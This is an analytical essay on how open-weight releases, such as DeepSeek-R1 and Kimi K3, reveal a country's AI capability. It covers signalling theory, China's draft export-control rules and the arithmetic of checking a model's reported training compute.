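# Open release of AI models as a public signal of national capability

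## What an open release can tell one country about another

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, posted its language model R1 on Hugging Face, a public website where developers share AI models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper released with it, gave a one-line command for downloading the model, and people who ran it found that it rivaled the best American models. The release changed what Americans believed about Chinese AI, and Williams (2025) wrote in *Winning the Defining Contest* that narratives of US leadership in AI "collapsed" that month.

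An open release gives foreign governments, companies and investors a competitor's technology to test for themselves, which they rarely get. How much they can infer about the developer's country depends on what the developer published and what they want to know.

### Weights, open and closed models, and the frontier

A large language model is a collection of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, which an algorithm adjusts during training until the system can predict and write text. Much of what the model has learned is stored in the weights, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) explains, so anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. DeepSeek's instructions for R1 assumed 16 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which is too many for most households but easily within reach of a ministry or a large company.

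Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and outsiders either use the model through an app or other paid service, as with GPT and Claude, or cannot use it at all.

"Open-weight" and "open source" mean different things, although politicians and journalists often confuse them. The developer of an open-weight model may keep its training data and training code secret, as *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of which models scientists use, notes. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) sets a slightly stricter standard, which requires the weights, a full account of the model's architecture, the tokenizer (which splits text into the units a model reads) and enough code to compute the probability of every possible output. The OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, describes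 openness as a spectrum, since a developer can open or restrict each component separately. The difference matters to a foreign observer because the weights are enough to find out what a model can do, but much of the evidence of how the company made it is in the parts that developers tend to withhold.

Developers also cannot recall a model's weights once they have released them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats this mainly as a safety problem, but it helps anyone assessing a rival. A company can change a closed service overnight or cut off foreign customers, whereas downloaded weights stay the same, so a second laboratory can repeat the first one's tests on them.

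The frontier is the highest capability any model has reached by a given date, and the public frontier counts only models that outsiders can use. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). This gap differs from the one between China and the United States, because American companies such as OpenAI and Google also publish open-weight models while keeping their most capable ones closed.

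### Published, possessed, and able to build

A government that studies a foreign model usually wants to know how good that model is, how good the other country's best published and unpublished models are, and how capable the country is of building the next one.

Anyone can run an openly released model, so other countries can test its abilities directly. The release also sets a minimum for the best model the country has. If a Chinese company publishes a model that solves a certain set of problems, at least one model in China can solve them, and China may have a better one that outsiders haven't seen. The absence of a strong release proves very little, because the country may have no strong model or may be holding one back. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic, the American maker of Claude, published a 244-page description of Claude Mythos Preview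 but gave the model only to selected partners. Anyone who judged American ability that month by the models open to the general public would have underestimated it.

The same difficulty affects comparisons over time. The public lag between two countries is the interval between one country's public models reaching some level of capability and the other's reaching the same level. The internal lag is that interval measured from when each country's developers first had such a model, released or not. Between having and publishing lies the release delay, and simple arithmetic connects the three quantities:

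public lag = internal lag + (follower's release delay − leader's release delay)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader has a model for three months before outsiders get it, and the follower has its own for one. If the follower's release comes eight months after the leader's, the follower had its model ten months after the leader did. The two gaps are the same only if both sides wait equally long before release, and an outsider who sees only release dates cannot tell whether they do.

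Capacity is the hardest of the three to infer from a released model. Frontier work requires talent, data, energy and computing infrastructure on a scale that only the United States and China can realistically supply, according to an essay in American Affairs. It also requires money, which buys much of the rest. A released model shows that its makers had enough of these inputs to train it. It is much weaker evidence that they have enough for a successor that needs several times the training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP).

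Moonshot AI, a Chinese company smaller and less well funded than the leading American developers, unveiled Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on July 17, 2026. On Moonshot's own benchmarks, it generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but fell short of Claude Fable 5. Three days after the unveiling, the company stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. The benchmark scores correctly suggested that Moonshot was close to the American leaders in model performance, but they did not measure its access to chips. The halt in subscriptions showed a shortage, which Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, speaking to Scientific American, attributed in part to US export controls.

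Better evidence on capacity tends to accumulate slowly, and some of it was available before R1. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) had been counting research papers for years. In natural-language processing, the field behind language models, its tracker put the US share of publications over five years at 24.8 percent and China's at 24.1 percent. It ranked Tsinghua University, where several key DeepSeek researchers had studied, third in the world. ASPI's *Could've seen it coming* noted that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, had described his core research team in 2024 as "all local".

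Patents suggest a similarly broad base. *Chinese Sputnik Moments?* (2026), by Josh Lerner of Harvard Business School and co-authors, used almost 14 million Chinese patent publications to examine technologies that the US Department of Defense considers critical. Corporate giants such as Huawei did not dominate the patenting, and universities played a much larger part than state-owned enterprises. Fortune (2026) contrasted these results with the usual reaction to events like DeepSeek's release, that a handful of Chinese firms have suddenly pulled ahead. Patent counts have well-known weaknesses as a measure of quality, although Lerner and co-authors found that Chinese patenting moves closely with other measures of innovation. Unlike such statistics, a release proves that somebody turned the inputs into a working system.

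### Signals and indices

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave this kind of inference its terms, "signals" and "indices", in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). A signal is an act meant to shape what others believe, and it may be honest or deceptive. An index is evidence that depends on the ability it reveals. Snyder's *Robert Jervis* (2000) summarises the distinction by saying that an actor can send signals "on the cheap", while indices are too costly to fake or too much a part of what the actor is. If a general announces that his army can cross a river, the announcement is a signal, and the crossing itself would be an index.

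By this standard, a press release about a new model is a pure signal. A company with a mediocre model can praise it as highly as a company with an excellent one, and if nobody outside the company can run the model, readers have to take the company's word for the benchmark scores too.

The decision to release a model is a signal, because the company chooses the date, the version and the comparisons in the announcement, and can choose them with a foreign audience in mind. The release also provides an index, the model's performance, which testers abroad can measure for themselves. They can download the model, give it a programming task its makers have never seen, and check whether the code runs. The announcement doesn't affect the result, and the only dependable way for a developer to pass such tests is to build a model that can do the work.

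Outsiders can also test closed models that are offered as a public service, so the index is not exclusive to open release, but open weights make it clearer. A customer who sends questions to a company's server cannot verify which model answered, or whether the company changed it between tests. Providers often supply more information about their systems, but *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* argues that in practice this does not generally remove the obstacles to reliable conclusions. A tester who has the weights also knows the model's size and can work out what it costs to run.

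Jervis knew that actors manipulate indices too, and AI developers have several ways of doing so. They can train a model on the questions in public tests, which raises its scores more than its ability. Testers respond with held-out benchmarks, whose questions are not public, so a model is unlikely to have trained on them. Developers can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. A distilled model has the abilities it displays, but part of the credit may belong to a laboratory in another country, so the model is good evidence of what a country possesses but weaker evidence of what it could have built alone.

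Independent testing makes it hard for a developer to appear stronger than it is, but a developer that wants to appear weaker can simply publish its second-best model, or nothing. Open releases are therefore less useful to a government that fears underestimating a rival than to one that fears overestimating it.

### Why ability is easier to read than intentions

Much of the writing on signals in AI policy is about how a government can convince others of its good intentions, rather than its capability. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines costly signals as statements or actions that would harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it failed to keep a promise or carry out a threat. The brief describes four mechanisms. A government can bind itself through public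 commitments. It can take on initial costs that it cannot recover, such as building testing facilities, or ongoing costs, such as continuing verification of its AI systems. It can also take on initial costs that it later partly recovers, for instance by developing models whose workings are easier to interpret.

An open release resembles a costly signal of goodwill, because the company gives away an expensive product and cannot take it back. By a test from game theory, a rival can learn about the company's intentions from the release only if a company with bad intentions would not have done the same.

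Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply the test to a case with much higher stakes. In their model, a state that expects to gain overwhelming power from AI wants to persuade a rival not to attack first. The rival cannot see whether the state is restrained or aggressive. If the state accepts a loss that is the same whatever it does later, the rival learns nothing, because an aggressive state has even more reason than a restrained one to avoid an attack and will accept the loss just as willingly. A loss that falls only on a state that breaks its word can achieve more, because once the loss is at least as large as the gain from breaking its word, even an aggressive state gains nothing by doing so.

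A company that publishes a model's weights gives up exclusive control on the day of release, and nothing its government does later changes how much the company has lost. The loss is also smaller than it looks. Moonshot can still sell access to Kimi K3 while other firms host it, and in Chan's account the release lets a company short of chips use computing capacity that others have built. Friendly and hostile countries could both find this attractive, so the release does little to distinguish them. It also does not commit anyone to publishing the next model.

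By the same test, however, releasing a strong model does show a laboratory's ability, because a weak laboratory could not release one.

Hickey (2024) argues in *The GPT Dilemma* that it is difficult to discern why a state is developing general-purpose models, because they are easy to convert from civilian to military use. Unlike a tank, which has a fairly narrow range of uses, a model that writes good code could serve a bank or a cyber command. Testing the model can show how well it writes code, but not which use the state intends.

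### A company publishes, a nation gets the credit

Companies make nearly all open releases, although the discussion above treats the country as the sender. *Decoding Intentions* warns that private firms' interests may conflict with those of their home state and that some signals are unintentional. For example, a start-up may publish a model to win customers, and a foreign defence ministry may misread the release as a deliberate statement about national power.

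Researchers usually use a simple rule to assign a model to a country. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* goes by where the original developer has its headquarters. This rule is workable, but it hides how much developers in one country build on models from another. Along with R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek released six smaller models, two of which build on Llama, a model from the American company Meta.

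Military readers are looser about which country they credit with an AI system. The best evidence comes from AlphaGo, the program with which DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. In *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI* (2025), Xiao collected more than 11,000 Chinese military publications and estimated what the military would have written without AlphaGo. The estimate used the synthetic control method, which builds an artificial comparison group from cases that the event did not affect. The military's publications on military AI rose significantly above that estimate, and the texts treated DeepMind's ability as a sign of American AI power, although the headquarters rule would have counted AlphaGo as British. Publications measure attention, not budgets or weapons. DeepMind never released AlphaGo's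 weights, so a public demonstration was enough for these writers to infer a country's capability from a firm's.

American observers have their own reasons for making that inference about China. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, argues that foreigners find it harder to tell civilian from military technology when private firms are subordinate to the state and civilian and military industry are closely integrated. Kot studies a single case, US export controls on China since the 1990s, and acknowledges that this limits how far the theory generalizes.

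DeepSeek fits the pattern. The Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot* reports that the company belongs to a heavily subsidised technology corridor in Hangzhou, and that people online have speculated that it benefits from state support. The Chinese military has also adopted DeepSeek's models, and a separate Jamestown Foundation analysis found that private companies won most of the military's contracts for tools that incorporate them. The military's adoption of the models is weaker evidence of a tie to DeepSeek than it may appear, because anyone can download and use an open-weight model without an arrangement with its developer. But the capability shown by the release is available to the Chinese state, whatever the company intended.

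Officials in the same government may interpret an open release differently. In a study of how states judge an adversary's intentions, Yarhi-Milo argues that personal biases and organisational interests shape which indicators people find credible, and so predicts that political leaders and intelligence agencies will rely on different ones. For example, an intelligence analyst may give most weight to test results and chip supplies, while a minister may be more influenced by a fall in the stock market.

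## Who decides to publish: company motives and China's export review

Until October 2026, Chinese AI companies largely decided for themselves whether to publish a model's weights. Since then, companies with the most capable models have had to register with the Ministry of Commerce before licensing those models for use abroad, and two have reportedly registered. How well a released model represents its country's best work depends on why the company published it and what the government was willing to allow.

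### Why companies give away their weights

Justin Wong, an engineer at Moonshot, explained in a blog post why the company openly released Kimi K2, a predecessor of Kimi K3, in July 2025. The first reason was reputation, since Wong thought a closed K2 would have attracted far less attention. The second was help from outside developers, who adapted the model to new hardware within a day, which Moonshot's small team could not have done. The last was that open release pushes a company to improve the model itself. A company that runs a closed service can hide a model's weaknesses with other software, for instance by sending different questions to different models, but a model whose weights anyone can run has to perform well without that help.

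Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that keeping a model closed gives only a temporary advantage, and that DeepSeek's lasting asset was its team's know-how. Researchers like to see others build on their work, so publishing helps a company recruit them. Liang described open release as more a cultural choice than a commercial one, and said DeepSeek would not switch to closed models.

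Z.ai, a Beijing company that grew out of Tsinghua University, released its models openly with foreign customers in mind. Zixuan Li, who works on its products, told the newsletter ChinaTalk in 2025 that many Western firms will not send their data to a Chinese company's servers. Those firms can still run an open-weight model on their own machines or rent it from an American host. This also suits a developer that is short of chips, as Moonshot was in July 2026, because the customer or host supplies the hardware.

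A company that publishes for reputation or recruitment has good reason to publish its best model, since a mediocre one would impress neither customers nor researchers. A company that publishes on principle should provide the most representative sample of its models, because it also publishes the disappointing ones. Until it has enough chips, a company also has reason to publish its largest models, since they are the hardest to serve and it gains most by letting others host them.

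The wish for foreign users is a weaker guarantee that a company will publish its strongest model. To win those users, it only has to publish something better than the other free models, and it may earn more by keeping its strongest model for paying customers. Alibaba did this in September 2025, when it kept Qwen3-Max closed but offered smaller Qwen3 models for download. Companies also change course. By October 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max had an open version, according to Rong Zhihui's *Nowhere to Run: China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World* (2026), whereas Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which has more than 2 trillion parameters, was closed. A foreign tester who looked only at downloadable models would have missed ERNIE 5.0.

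DeepSeek's circumstances have changed since Liang's interview. It reportedly raised $15 billion from Tencent and the battery maker CATL in October 2026 (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*). Investors who put in that much will presumably want revenue, and a closed model is easier to charge for. Nothing suggests that DeepSeek has abandoned open release, but a promise from 2024 is now weak evidence of what it will publish in 2027.

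Jie Tang, the founder of Z.ai, which releases open models itself, said at a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that Chinese open models had led some people to believe China had overtaken the United States. He warned that the gap might in fact be widening, because American developers kept most of their models closed.

### Countries that publish partly to be noticed

Some developers outside the United States and China publish models partly to gain recognition for their country. Governments fund or support most of these developers, and releasing an open-weight model is a fairly cheap way to show that a country can train one.

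| Country | Model and developer | A recent result |
|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral Large 3, from the start-up Mistral | In December 2025 it entered LMArena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers, in second place among open models that do not reason step by step |
| United Arab Emirates | Falcon H1R, from the state-funded Technology Innovation Institute | In January 2026 the institute reported 88.1 percent on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, for a model of only 7 billion parameters |
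| United Arab Emirates | K2 Think, from a university in Abu Dhabi and the company G42 | In September 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich found that some of its test problems were also in its training data |
| Switzerland | Apertus, from two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre | In September 2025 its makers published the training code and data recipe with the weights, and reported scores close to the best fully open models on multilingual tests |
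| South Korea | A national programme in which teams compete for state support | In January 2026 the government cut the field from five teams to three, and dropped Naver Cloud partly because its model used components from Alibaba's Qwen |

National prestige gives these developers a reason both to show their best work and to exaggerate it. K2 Think's makers advertised it as a match for much larger models, but the Zurich researchers concluded that its evaluation overstated its ability. K2 Think was also built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, so part of its ability came from Alibaba's work. The Korean government was so strict with Naver Cloud because it wanted proof that its teams could do without foreign models.

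Apertus may be less capable than the best model Switzerland could build. Before training began, its developers excluded text whose owners had opted out of AI training, and no test of the finished weights would reveal this exclusion. A team that ignored the opt-outs could probably have got better scores from the same computers.

### How Beijing came to review exports

The Chinese state has encouraged open release while worrying about it. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping backed both openness and control. That same month, Reuters reported talks on curbing foreign access to Chinese AI, including unreleased models.

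Officials had already begun drafting new export rules in the first half of 2026, according to *What Is the "Chinese AI Ban" About?*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Research institutes, industry bodies and leading AI companies took part. Two lawyers who joined the discussions, Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei of the Dacheng law firm, told Yuyuan Tantian that the technical criteria kept changing between drafts to match developments in the industry.

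Rong traces the rules to the proposed sale of a company rather than to an open release. Manus, an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself), became famous in the spring of 2025, and its makers moved their headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore that summer. In December the American company Meta announced that it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Several Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks, and in April 2026 the state planning commission ordered the parties to cancel the deal. Manus announced in August that it would remain independent. Rong thinks the case did much to turn one-off interventions into standing rules.

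If Rong is right, Beijing's main concern was stopping foreigners from acquiring Chinese technology that nobody else had. An open release is a different kind of loss, because every country gets the same weights and the company keeps its staff and methods. The rules that followed treat open releases quite differently from foreign acquisitions.

### What Announcement No. 48 covers

On October 16, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI (large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing), 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. Xie and Huang (2026), in *The Commerce Ministry Explains Its Revision of the Export Catalogue*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, counted 14 of the 40 as prohibited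 and 26 as restricted. Companies cannot export prohibited technologies, but they can apply for a licence to export restricted ones.

The ministries put the technical thresholds in an annex. As Rong summarises it, the core technology of a large model falls under the restrictions if it meets any one of three conditions:

- training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- capability among the top ten in the world

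Yuyuan Tantian reports the same figures. The usual estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter per training token (piece of text). For DeepSeek V3, on which the company built R1, this gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly one-thirtieth of the threshold.

Meeting any one of the three conditions is enough, so a developer cannot avoid review just by training efficiently. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which is below the size limit, but Rong places it in the world's top ten. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. The ranking threshold also rises as the leading models improve, while the other two stay fixed until officials change them. *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on the Export Catalogue* (CCTV News, 2026) quotes the ministry as promising to remove technologies that are no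 longer advanced. Which models meet the ranking condition will depend heavily on whose ranking the ministries use, because a model can be fifth on one leaderboard and fifteenth on another.

A model of any size can fall under the draft rules because of its training data. The draft prohibits the export of models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service, and restricts the export of those trained on "important data", a lower category. It also restricts the export of agents above a certain performance level, with criteria such as breaking a job into at least 20 linked steps and completing 90 percent of them. It prohibits the export of agents that mainly serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. If the ministries adopt the draft, companies will not be able to lawfully publish the systems closest to the state, which matters to anyone who uses releases to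 judge Chinese military or government AI.

For other models, the consequences depend on how the technology leaves the country. Companies had asked specifically about this, and the ministry answered in some detail.

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights or papers that are already public | Outside the controls |
| New open release of restricted AI technology | Automatic licence |
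| Paid access through an API (a connection between programs), app or website | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version that runs on a user's device | Outside the controls |
| Installation on the company's own cloud abroad | Within the controls, with an automatic licence available |
| Other installation of a restricted model on servers abroad | Within the controls, with a licence required |

The ministry says that with an automatic licence a company can export almost as soon as it files. Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans Exports of 40 Technologies* (2026) notes that the draft exempts models that are already open, while future open releases still need a licence, though an easy one to get. The exemption therefore covers DeepSeek V4-Pro and the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, but not ERNIE 5.0, because Baidu never released it openly.

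The draft could even encourage companies to publish their models. A developer that wants foreign banks or ministries to run its largest model on their own servers would have to apply for a licence each time, but a single open release under an automatic licence would serve them all. Developers that sell only online access would gain nothing from this, because the draft does not cover their business.

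### What already applies

The catalogue is a draft. The public could comment on it from October 16 to November 15, and the announcement gives no date for a final version. The prohibitions, licences and exemptions described above do not take effect until the ministries adopt the revision.

The registration requirement, by contrast, took effect on the day of the announcement and continues past the end of the comment period, until the revised catalogue comes into force. A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or passes into the control of a foreign owner. The ministry can add other cases by notice, and exports that were under way on October 16 are also covered. The company enters its own details and the recipient's, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected value of the export. This information suits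 a deal between two firms, but a company that posts weights on a public website has no particular recipient or destination to report, and usually no price.

The ministry says it wants to gauge demand for such exports and prevent risks. Companies judge for themselves whether a technology falls under the requirement, according to Yicai's *What Are the Considerations and Requirements for Registration before Export?* (2026). The announcement describes no step at which an official approves or rejects a registration. Officials could presumably still ask a company informally to wait, as they could in any country.

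On October 22 Yuyuan Tantian wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax, a Chinese AI company based in Shanghai, had registered without difficulty and had completed open releases and licensing for use abroad. English-language reports made this sound more like a ruling. Stan's headline described the companies as "cleared" to take their models abroad, and Stan used a translation in which they had "obtained" rights. The Chinese sentence describes companies that registered and went ahead, and it doesn't name any model or mention any conditions. V4-Pro had been public since April, so DeepSeek's registration presumably concerned something newer or a licensing agreement.

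The registrations also did not open foreign markets to DeepSeek or MiniMax. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models, and that the rules concern the transfer of the technology itself. The only source for the registrations is a post from an account linked to state television, meant to reassure investors and foreign analysts that China was not closing its doors. DeepSeek and MiniMax did not immediately reply when Reuters asked for comment.

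### What a cleared release would reveal

If the Chinese government reviews a model before foreigners can download it, the model's release might mean that Beijing is content for its rivals to have it. Foreigners could then learn more from a release than before about the government's intentions, but less about the best model in the country, because officials could have held back something better. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) supports at least the premise by presenting the draft as part of China's competition with Washington.

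Whether the conclusion follows depends on how often the government would refuse. Suppose a foreign analyst thinks it equally likely that Beijing is relaxed about sharing AI and that it is restrictive. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, gives

odds after clearance = odds before × (chance that a relaxed government clears the release ÷ chance that a restrictive one does)

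To illustrate with invented numbers, a demanding review might clear 90 percent of releases under a relaxed government and 30 percent under a restrictive one. If an analyst starts out thinking it 50 percent likely that Beijing is relaxed, a clearance triples the odds and raises that estimate to 75 percent. If approval is nearly automatic, the clearance rates might be 99 and 95 percent, and a clearance raises the estimate only to 51 percent.

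The October documents fit the second case better. The draft gives open releases automatic licences, and the present system requires only registration. Yuyuan Tantian notes that the ministry explained what the rules exclude at greater length than what they cover, and Liu Hongmei expects no disruption to companies' plans abroad. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) call the revision routine and say that companies can still export restricted technologies if they follow the rules. All these sources have an interest in sounding calm, Global Times and Yuyuan Tantian because of their state ties. But the exemptions are in the ministries' own documents, and a government that meant to stop open releases is unlikely to have included them.

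On this reading, a Chinese release in late 2026 means much the same as one a year earlier. It shows the minimum capability the country has, and the company's motives are still the best guide to how much more capable its private models might be. The state has the most influence over systems trained on core data or built for defence, which companies were unlikely to publish anyway.

One reason to take the review more seriously is that officials could later use it to restrict open releases. It gives them advance notice of the models foreign governments care about most, since the draft covers any model in the global top ten. Developers would still need a licence, even if it is automatic, and the ministry promises only that filing and export will "basically" coincide. The ministry can also amend the catalogue. If relations with Washington worsened, Beijing could withdraw the easy treatment of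 open releases without building a new system, and the July talks reported by Reuters suggest that some officials have at least considered going further.

A refusal would be much more informative than a clearance. With the invented figures for near-automatic approval, a relaxed government refuses 1 release in 100 and a restrictive one refuses 5, so a single refusal would raise the analyst's estimate that Beijing is restrictive from 50 to 83 percent. But outsiders would probably never hear of the refusal. They would see a model arrive late or not at all, which a shortage of chips or a failed training run could also cause.

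Even if every model passed the review, the time it took could distort comparisons between countries. If it added a month to the release delay of every leading Chinese model while American developers went on as before, China would appear to fall a month further behind, judged by public releases, even though its laboratories were building models as fast as before. The lawyers who helped with the draft told Yuyuan Tantian that they were waiting for clearer instructions on how the procedure will work.

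## What can be learned from a downloaded model and its technical report

In mid-July 2026, Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as an online service, and its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), promised the weights by July 27. Moonshot then released them with a 47-page technical report and, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), some of the software it uses to run large models. Until then, customers could try K3 on any task but could not work out how much computing had gone into it. DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* pointed out at the time that Moonshot had not yet disclosed how many of its 2.8 trillion parameters the model uses for each piece of text.

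The table compares what a foreign government or company can check with each form of access.

| What an outsider wants to know | Announcement only | Access through a service | Weights | Weights and a detailed report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well the model does on new tasks | Developer's word | Testable, but the developer receives the questions | Testable in private | Testable, and outsiders can repeat the developer's own tests |
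| Whether the model has changed since the last test | No | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Size and architecture | Whatever the developer states | Rough guesses from speed and price | Yes | Yes, with the reasons for the design |
| Cost of running it | No | Only the price | Measurable | Measurable |
| Training compute | No | No | Only by assuming an amount of training data | An estimate to compare with the reported chip-hours |
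| Training data | Developer's word | Developer's word | Very little | Developer's description |
| All the chips the developer has | No | Hints, such as rationing | No | Usually only those used for the final training run |

Even a careful announcement is an unstable basis for judging a model. On launch day Moonshot gave K3 a score of 73.2 on Toolathlon-Verified, a test of how well models use software tools. The model card released with the weights, titled *Kimi K3*, lists a score of 76.5. Small changes in settings can cause differences of this size. The card lists the settings for each test, so a laboratory with the weights can rerun the test and compare its result with the two scores.

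### What the weights add

A company that downloaded K3 in July still had the same model in November, when Moonshot published the weights of a successor, K3.1 Pro. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Sebastian Raschka used the published files to show how the design had changed. Of the model's 93 layers, 69 kept the same mechanism for handling earlier text. The other 24 had looked back over all of the earlier text, but in K3.1 Pro they select up to 2,048 positions at a time. Customers of an online service might have noticed that the new version behaved differently, but they would have had to guess why.

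Testers who run a model on their own machines also keep their questions private. A defence ministry testing whether a foreign model can find flaws in the ministry's networks would rather not send the details to the model's developer. The developer would learn what worried the ministry and could train its next model on the questions.

Outsiders can also train the model further to see how much more it can do. *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026) describes how Applied Compute did this. The company had to redesign parts of its software to handle a model of K3's size before it could train a coding agent from it. A government that wanted to do the same would need a well-equipped laboratory or a contractor. Applied Compute sells such training, so Feng and Bertoncini have an interest in presenting it as practical.

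The files also show where a design came from. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on how models retrieve earlier text, takes K3's layout from its released configuration. Of the model's layers, 69 keep a fixed-size summary of earlier text, and the other 24, about a quarter of the total, can access all of it. Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model that Moonshot published the year before, has almost the same proportion and pattern. K3 is thus roughly a 58-fold enlargement of a design that Moonshot had already tried on a small scale. This is more useful than another test score to an analyst judging what Moonshot might build next, because the company's small published models may preview its large ones.

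Running costs are the easiest thing to measure directly. K3 uses about four bits to store each weight, so its weights take up roughly 1.4 terabytes. The weights alone would fill the memory of 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and Moonshot recommends 64 chips or more for efficient service. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, publishes measurements of K3's speed and cost on different chips, which anyone can compare with Moonshot's price of $15 per million output tokens. If the measured cost were well above the price, Moonshot would be subsidising its customers, and the low price would be little evidence of the company's efficiency.

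The same comparison is much harder for closed American models, because outsiders can see the price but not the hardware. scaling01 (2026) notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier* that model size and true serving cost are mostly unknown, so the usual comparisons of the two countries leave them out. Two models with equal scores may need very different numbers of chips, which an analyst can measure for the Chinese model but only guess for the American one.

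### Checking DeepSeek-V3's training compute

DeepSeek published V3, the model on which it built R1, in December 2024. Like K3, V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, and those active parameters determine most of the compute needed for training. When the model processes a token, it performs two operations for each active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more, so the usual formula for training compute counts six operations per active parameter for each token.

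DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that the full training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. An analyst can check this against the formula's estimate of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3's 14.8 trillion tokens. The total is about 10 billion chip-seconds, so each chip must have averaged about 330 trillion useful operations per second.

The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 made to comply with US export rules. According to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), it has the same computing power but slower connections between chips. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 990 trillion operations per second in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI training. DeepSeek's chips would therefore have worked at about a third of their BF16 peak, which is ordinary for a large training run because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. DeepSeek did much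 of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format that runs about twice as fast, so the chips probably used a smaller share of their available speed, but the reported hours are plausible either way.

The check also limits how far DeepSeek could have understated its chip hours. Training a model of this size on this much text would have taken about 920,000 hours even with the chips running constantly at their BF16 peak, and about 460,000 at their 8-bit peak, so a claim of 300,000 would have been physically impossible. Other details in the report are also consistent with each other. DeepSeek gives 3.7 days per trillion tokens on a cluster of 2,048 chips, which comes to 55 days for all 14.8 trillion, and it says this stage took less than two months.

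But outsiders can confirm only one of the inputs, the 37 billion active parameters, from the weights. The token count and the hours are DeepSeek's own figures. If the company had reported half the true number for both, the implied speed per chip would have been the same and the check would not have revealed the error. The formula also leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier text. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* calculates that, in this design, that work takes about as much computation as the rest once there are some 5,000 earlier tokens. The true total is therefore somewhat above 3.3 × 10^24.

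Independent measurements of chip speed help show what is realistic. In *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, Patel and Nishball (2025) collected results from training runs on more than 2,000 H100s, including one for a model of about V3's size. An analyst can compare the speed implied by a developer's figures with these results. A claim far above them would be suspect even if it were below the theoretical peak.

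### How a rental bill became the price of DeepSeek

DeepSeek's widely quoted figure of $5.576 million is 2.788 million GPU hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. In September 2025 the company published figures for R1, based on the same price, in the supplementary material to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025).

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
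|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final training as an assistant | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating example answers for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The rent is hypothetical, because DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres. The V3 report states that the total excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The total also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the chips. It is a fair estimate of the cost of repeating the final training run for somebody who already had the data, the code and the knowledge of what works.

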